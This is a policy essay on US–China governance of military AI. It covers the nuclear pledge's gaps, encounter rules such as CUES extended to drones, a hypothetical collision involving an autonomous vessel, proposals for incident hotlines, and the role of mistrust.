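Xi and Biden made the nuclear pledge in Lima on 16 November 2024. It is a political commitment with no legal force, and it covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon. In a 2025 commentary for RSIS, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani stress that it leaves much out. Before deciding, leaders depend on nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links, procedures and people that would tell them of an attack and carry their orders. The pledge does not restrict AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or the software that helps commanders compare options.

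An AI error could lead to a nuclear strike without either country breaking the pledge, because a human would still make the decision. For example, AI in an early-warning system could mistake a routine rocket launch for a missile. An analyst with only a few minutes might trust the software, a general might pass on the warning, and the president might order retaliation.

Mennesson and Harjani think such an error plausible because secrecy limits the data available for training these systems, which may therefore handle unfamiliar events badly. People under pressure also tend to defer to a machine that seems precise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, adds that the error could start well outside the nuclear forces. He worries that AI in ordinary sensors and intelligence tools will shape what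 leaders believe without their knowing it. He would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

Both sources acknowledge that AI might also prevent mistakes by detecting launches more accurately, but Shanahan expects the dangers of faster decisions and weaker human involvement to outweigh the benefits. His argument is a good reason to regulate early warning and decision support, but it shows why a simple ban would be hard to draft.

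Verification is difficult even for the narrow promise. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer or a program authorises a launch. An inspector would need access to some of either country's most secret systems, and engineers could change the software the day after an inspection. Sun expects little openness soon and names verification and mistrust among the obstacles. Experts outside the two governments also disagree about the facts. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A month later, Mennesson and Harjani wrote that both China and the United States had been exploring it.

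If Shanahan is right, the two leaders gave up something neither wanted. The pledge could still be a useful start. Chatham House valued it mainly as proof that the major powers could agree on anything in this area. Five months before Lima, Tong Zhao had predicted that Chinese leaders might accept a general principle against letting AI authorise nuclear use, and that their approval could then encourage officials to discuss how to apply it. Chinese leaders did accept the principle, but there is little public sign that those discussions have followed.

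Zhou's call in April 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear weapons was broader than the pledge. Taken literally, it would also rule out AI in early warning and decision support. Zhou may have meant only the decision to launch, but his centre's one-line paraphrase is too short to show whether he did. His colleague Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and prefers to look for red lines that both sides could accept.

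The two governments may since have gone further. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend well beyond nuclear weapons, and further than Mennesson and Harjani thought likely a year earlier. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because it also covers an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds.

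### Two powers or all of them

Zhou wants China and the United States to write the rules for military AI first because they lead in the technology. Two governments can negotiate faster than a hundred, and a rule that either rejects would achieve little. Sun agrees that no framework can work without both countries but says he is not proposing a "G2", a world run by two powers. He suggests that the two countries bring Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear pledge and take it to the United Nations.

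Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, disagrees with Zhou less than their positions suggest. In the Tsinghua lecture that Yang reports, he suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wished that Washington and Beijing would take it up bilaterally. He also said countries broadly agree that AI should be kept entirely out of nuclear command and control, which is a stricter standard than the pledge.

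His moratorium differs from Zhou's confidence-building measures because it would limit what each side can build. It therefore faces a problem that Zhou himself raised in 2021, the reluctance to give up costly capabilities. The scientists would also have to choose thresholds that a rival could detect. A limit on the number of drones that one operator controls would be hard to verify, because an outsider watching a swarm cannot count its operators.

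Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without producing a treaty, and they agreed to begin drafting rules only in November 2026. They still disagree about whether any rules should be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding ones. Geiss's doubts about a global convention in the short term still look sound.

Tong Zhao's account of Chinese diplomacy partly supports both camps. He finds that Beijing prefers private bilateral channels for serious exchanges and multilateral forums for publicity, which favours Zhou's approach. But he also thinks widely supported international norms gradually influence Chinese policy, so the slow work in Geneva could make a later bargain with Washington easier.

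CUES, the agreement Zhou praises most, took the slower, multilateral route. Zhou has recounted that New Zealand first proposed it in 1994. The navies did not approve the version that the US–China memorandum draws on until 2014. The 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better precedent for letting two powers go first.

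## Applying encounter rules to AI-enabled systems

CUES and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement were written for crewed craft, though CUES also includes uncrewed aircraft. Neither applied to two incidents involving drones.

### A seized glider and a downed drone

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship in the South China Sea seized an American underwater glider, a small, unarmed craft that gathers data about the water. China returned it within days. CUES did not cover the glider. In *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes*, Huang quotes Yan Yan, a maritime law expert at a Chinese government think tank, who said the navies could add an appendix on such craft.

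In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, pointed out that CUES still left out uncrewed vessels more than seven years later, and that the 2014 memorandum on encounters appeared to do so too. Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. If its definitions had included the glider, China would have broken an explicit commitment.

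On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, dumping fuel and flying in front of it, and then struck it. The drone crashed. Shugart says the pilot's conduct would have breached the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Shugart does not think a better definition would have saved the drone. In his longer report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), he writes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state from violating an agreement if it wants to. The Chinese crew that took the glider also acted on purpose. The case for extending the rules to drones therefore has to rest on encounters in which both sides would prefer to avoid trouble.

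We can learn little about AI from either incident, since people made the dangerous decisions in both. But the incidents suggest that losing a drone is less likely to cause a crisis than losing a pilot. The 2001 collision off Hainan killed a man and caused a diplomatic crisis, while the loss of the MQ-9 did neither. Shugart thinks governments may come to use drones as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to put pressure on a rival and still step back. But they may also harass each other's drones more often.

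### A hypothetical meeting at night

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed, autonomous Chinese patrol vessel is crossing the South China Sea at night when an American destroyer approaches from its right. They are six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, so they will collide in twelve minutes unless one turns. Under the collision regulations, the Chinese vessel should give way and the destroyer should hold its course.

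An officer on the destroyer calls the uncrewed vessel on channel 16, as CUES advises. An operator at a Chinese base might hear the call over a satellite link and reply, or the vessel's software might send its own message. The vessel might also lack the equipment for either, and Shugart notes that CUES provides no means of communicating with uncrewed craft. If no reply comes, the officer cannot tell whether the link is broken or the Chinese side is refusing to answer.

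Even if a voice answers and says that a human is in control, the Americans cannot check. Shugart lists this among the facts that a rival cannot readily verify, because autonomy is mostly software and the same hull can sail with or without a human in control. A special light for autonomous vessels would have the same weakness, since anyone can switch it on or off.

To avoid a collision, though, the captain only needs to know whether the vessel will turn. Whether a person or software is steering matters more if the captain wants to warn the vessel away from the destroyer. A human operator would probably understand a threat, while software might not respond or might respond unexpectedly. Shugart warns that a rival might provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how its owners have programmed it.

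At two miles the uncrewed vessel has still not turned, so the destroyer turns instead. The software then reacts late, in the wrong direction, and the two collide. The collision regulations place responsibility on the owner, master and crew. But Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues write in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that international law is unclear on whether a remote operator counts as a master. They add that scholars still dispute whether an uncrewed craft is legally a vessel, although the United States and four close allies treat such craft as ships in at least some situations. If no operator was watching, responsibility traces back to whoever approved the software or ordered the voyage, and outsiders would struggle to identify that person. China and the United States could avoid the problem by agreeing that each navy is responsible for whatever its uncrewed vessels do.

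A hotline call would not have come in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), says Beijing may take days to settle on a response before anyone answers. Only a direct link to the vessel's operators or an automatic signal could have helped within twelve minutes. Ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre as the regulations require. An uncrewed vessel could switch these on whenever it lost its link or detected a fault, but it could not signal a fault that its software had not detected.

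The hotline would be useful the next morning if Beijing wanted to say that it had lost control of the vessel. By then the Americans might have pulled the wreck from the water to examine its software. That would reverse the roles in the glider dispute, and the memorandum's rule on salvage would probably not protect the Chinese vessel either.

### Shugart's rules for drones

Shugart's CNAS report addresses most of the problems in this case. He proposes amending existing agreements because both countries already accept them. The United States would first declare, ideally with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, that it will apply the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 air annex and CUES to its uncrewed craft. It would then use its maritime talks with China to negotiate small amendments so that the agreements explicitly cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft.

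The last step is a fuller agreement. Both sides would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could reach uncrewed ones. They would avoid blinding the sensors that drones use to navigate or jamming the links that control them, and would keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. In the article, Shugart adds a procedure for announcing that a craft has "gone rogue" and would let either side, in a crisis, declare zones where drones would operate unarmed.

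Zhou's main test for a rule is whether the other side can see if a navy is following it. The other side can observe a drone's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, but not its level of autonomy or its instructions for responding to an attack. His ban on nuclear weapons aboard drones is an odd choice under this test, because he lists their presence among the things that are hard to verify, yet the ban is the only measure he would not let either side suspend.

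The right to suspend everything else is a large concession. Shugart tested his measures in a tabletop exercise on a hypothetical crisis and concluded that governments might set them aside in a real one, partly because they would want to use drones as an intermediate step in escalation. He expects the measures to help earlier, by reducing incidents in ordinary times. That is a reasonable aim, though more modest than hoping the rules will hold when war is close.

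### Later proposals

CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, covers conventional military AI in general, not only drones. Stokes and Remler ask what should happen when one country's autonomous ship collides with another's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. They don't answer these questions, but want officers from both countries to work on them so that each side can tell the other's accidents from its intended actions. They want the officers to move towards shared standards later. They also want experts to discuss how to carry out the nuclear pledge.

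In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, divides an AI crisis into four phases: something goes wrong, a military system acts, the action causes harm, and the injured country responds. The cause may be a technical fault or a government's decision, but the injured country sees only the action. Sisson admits that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely such crises are. Her framework helps officials decide what to discuss, without giving captains rules to follow.

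Sisson made a more specific proposal in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which also includes proposals by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different amounts of autonomy.

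Qi Haotian of Peking University, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), proposes a hotline used only to establish whether an apparent AI malfunction is real, contained, spreading or faked. The two sides would agree in advance on a short form covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, confidence about who was responsible, signs of fakery and steps taken to contain the problem. They would leave blame for later. This design is better suited to uncertainty than an ordinary call between ministers, because a caller who did not yet know what had gone wrong could still fill in part of the form.

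Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, comes closest to connecting these ideas with encounters at sea. In his reply to Sisson, he suggests that both countries require a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters such as air intercepts. He also suggests that they give notice of drone-swarm exercises and agree on ways to confirm that a voice on the crisis line is not an AI forgery.

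Other writers have borrowed directly from the maritime agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 agreement, under which militaries would share information about deployed systems that use machine learning. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the 1998 maritime talks as a guide and recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda.

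Sisson and Jiang took part in a dialogue that Zhou's centre convenes with Brookings, but Zhou does not appear to have publicly endorsed any of these measures. Several overlap with things he has said. In 2021 he wanted both countries to refrain from cyberattacks on military command networks. This is stricter than Sisson's rule, which would still allow attacks ordered by a human. Jiang's limits on AI in nuclear weapons are close to what Zhou asked for in 2024.

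### Rules for behaviour that others can see

An obvious objection is that software is hard to inspect, which already weakens the nuclear pledge. Kahl thinks this problem is worse for AI than for older technologies because the same software may be used in civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI may look exactly like one that does not.

This objection is serious when applied to a limit on AI, but much weaker when applied to a rule about safe distance. CUES never required a captain to read the other captain's orders, and a destroyer's radar can show whether a Chinese drone kept clear, whoever or whatever was steering. Crews can watch a drone from their own ship, so checking compliance requires no inspectors. That might also suit Beijing, which, according to Shugart's CNAS report, tends to think that verification favours the stronger side and should follow trust.

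A good record is less reassuring for software than for an experienced crew. An update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, and a program that has handled a hundred ordinary crossings may fail in an unusual one. Navies could reduce this risk by announcing major changes in how their drones manoeuvre, without revealing the code.

The speed of AI-enabled systems is a stronger objection to hotlines than to encounter rules. Countries agree on rules in advance so that nobody has to consult during an encounter, which was Zhou's own argument for CUES in 2014. Software can apply a simple rule faster than a crew can, and Shugart notes that human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea. Much of the seamanship in CUES would be harder to program because captains must judge each other's intentions. A fixed minimum distance would suit machines better, but CUES and the air annex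 both avoid setting one.

### AI that never meets anyone

Encounter rules cannot govern much of military AI, because a foreign captain cannot observe it. AI tools that pick targets, summarise intelligence or recommend a response work inside command centres. Qi argues that AI is spreading through whole systems of people and machines, so countries have to manage much more than a few dangerous weapons.

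Cyber operations at least bring the two sides into contact, though neither may know who the other is. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

The best answer to this objection is to use other parts of crisis management, such as Qi's channel and Jiang's hotline, which don't depend on a visible encounter. But these take time, and an automated exchange in cyberspace may be over before anyone makes the first call. Sisson's rule would help more at that speed because it requires a human decision before the most dangerous kind of attack, but the victim could not confirm afterwards that a human had made it. Rules for cyber operations and decision support therefore depend much more on trust than rules for drones at sea do.

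### Distrust in Beijing and Washington

Two of Zhou's colleagues doubt that the trust exists. Xiao (2025), in a reply to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes the rivalry over AI as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao Qian sees rebuilding basic trust as the only way forward and would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as principles for AI safety.

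In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) similarly recommends deepening the principles the two countries already share rather than "rushing into substantive military dialogues", because secrecy and mistrust stand in the way. Nine days earlier, Stokes and Remler had called military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two governments, arguing that both want to avoid unintended escalation.

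Sun was less cautious in his reply to Sisson, where he suggested advance notice of AI deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. All of these would require fairly substantive military talks. Xiao has also supported exploring confidence-building measures for military AI. They seem to object more to the timing than to the measures themselves.

Events since May have mostly been in line with Sun's advice. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November on a broader principle of human involvement, but that neither government has explained how it will work. Waiting for trust is also risky, because both navies are meanwhile putting more drones to sea. The 1972 agreement is a fair counterexample to Xiao and Sun's argument, since Washington and Moscow signed it while they were still enemies.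 Shugart's first step does not need Chinese consent, although he concedes that an American declaration might make Beijing more suspicious.

Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, thinks China's conduct at sea makes it hard to trust Beijing with rules for a new technology. China rejected the 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and Browne finds it ironic that Xi courts developing countries as a leader in AI while Chinese vessels fire water cannon at Philippine boats. Paul Reichler, the American lawyer who represented the Philippines in the 2016 case, partly disagrees. He told Browne that China still tries to justify its actions under international law because it cares about its reputation.

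Browne's criticism is mostly about China's ambition to lead the world on AI, and it is strong on that subject. It is less damaging to the case for an agreement between rivals, which does not require exemplary behaviour from either. Soviet warships bumped American ones in 1988, long after both countries had accepted rules against it, yet Shugart still considers the 1972 agreement largely successful. But China's behaviour limits what the United States can expect. A rule for drones would probably help when Beijing wants to avoid an accident, but do little when it wants to drive someone away.

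### Accidents and the fear of a first strike

The case for all of these rules depends on accidents being worth worrying about. Shugart, who wants the rules, acknowledges that few major wars have begun by accident, but he thinks the danger is greater between China and the United States because both have strong reasons to strike first. A navy that fires its missiles first may destroy much of the enemy's fleet within minutes, so leaders who believe an attack has begun have little time to find out whether they are wrong.

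Deliberate uses of AI may frighten Beijing more. In *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. Qi explains that this is destabilising because a country that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike may feel it has to use them early in a crisis or lose them. Such fears also drive an arms race, in which each side builds more for fear of falling behind.

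Neither a code for drones nor an incident hotline would ease that fear. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) makes this point about the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, saying they would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries. She thinks such arrangements can still lower the risk of accidental escalation. To deal with the missile problem, the two governments would have to limit what they build or how they use it, and those limits are the hardest for them to verify.

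The two dangers are also connected. If Chinese commanders believed that American AI had found their missiles, they would be less patient about an unexplained collision at sea. Encounter rules could make such a collision less likely, but they would not remove the fear that makes it so dangerous. Accidents are probably the more frequent problem and easier to negotiate about, but the arms race does more to determine how much damage an accident could do.
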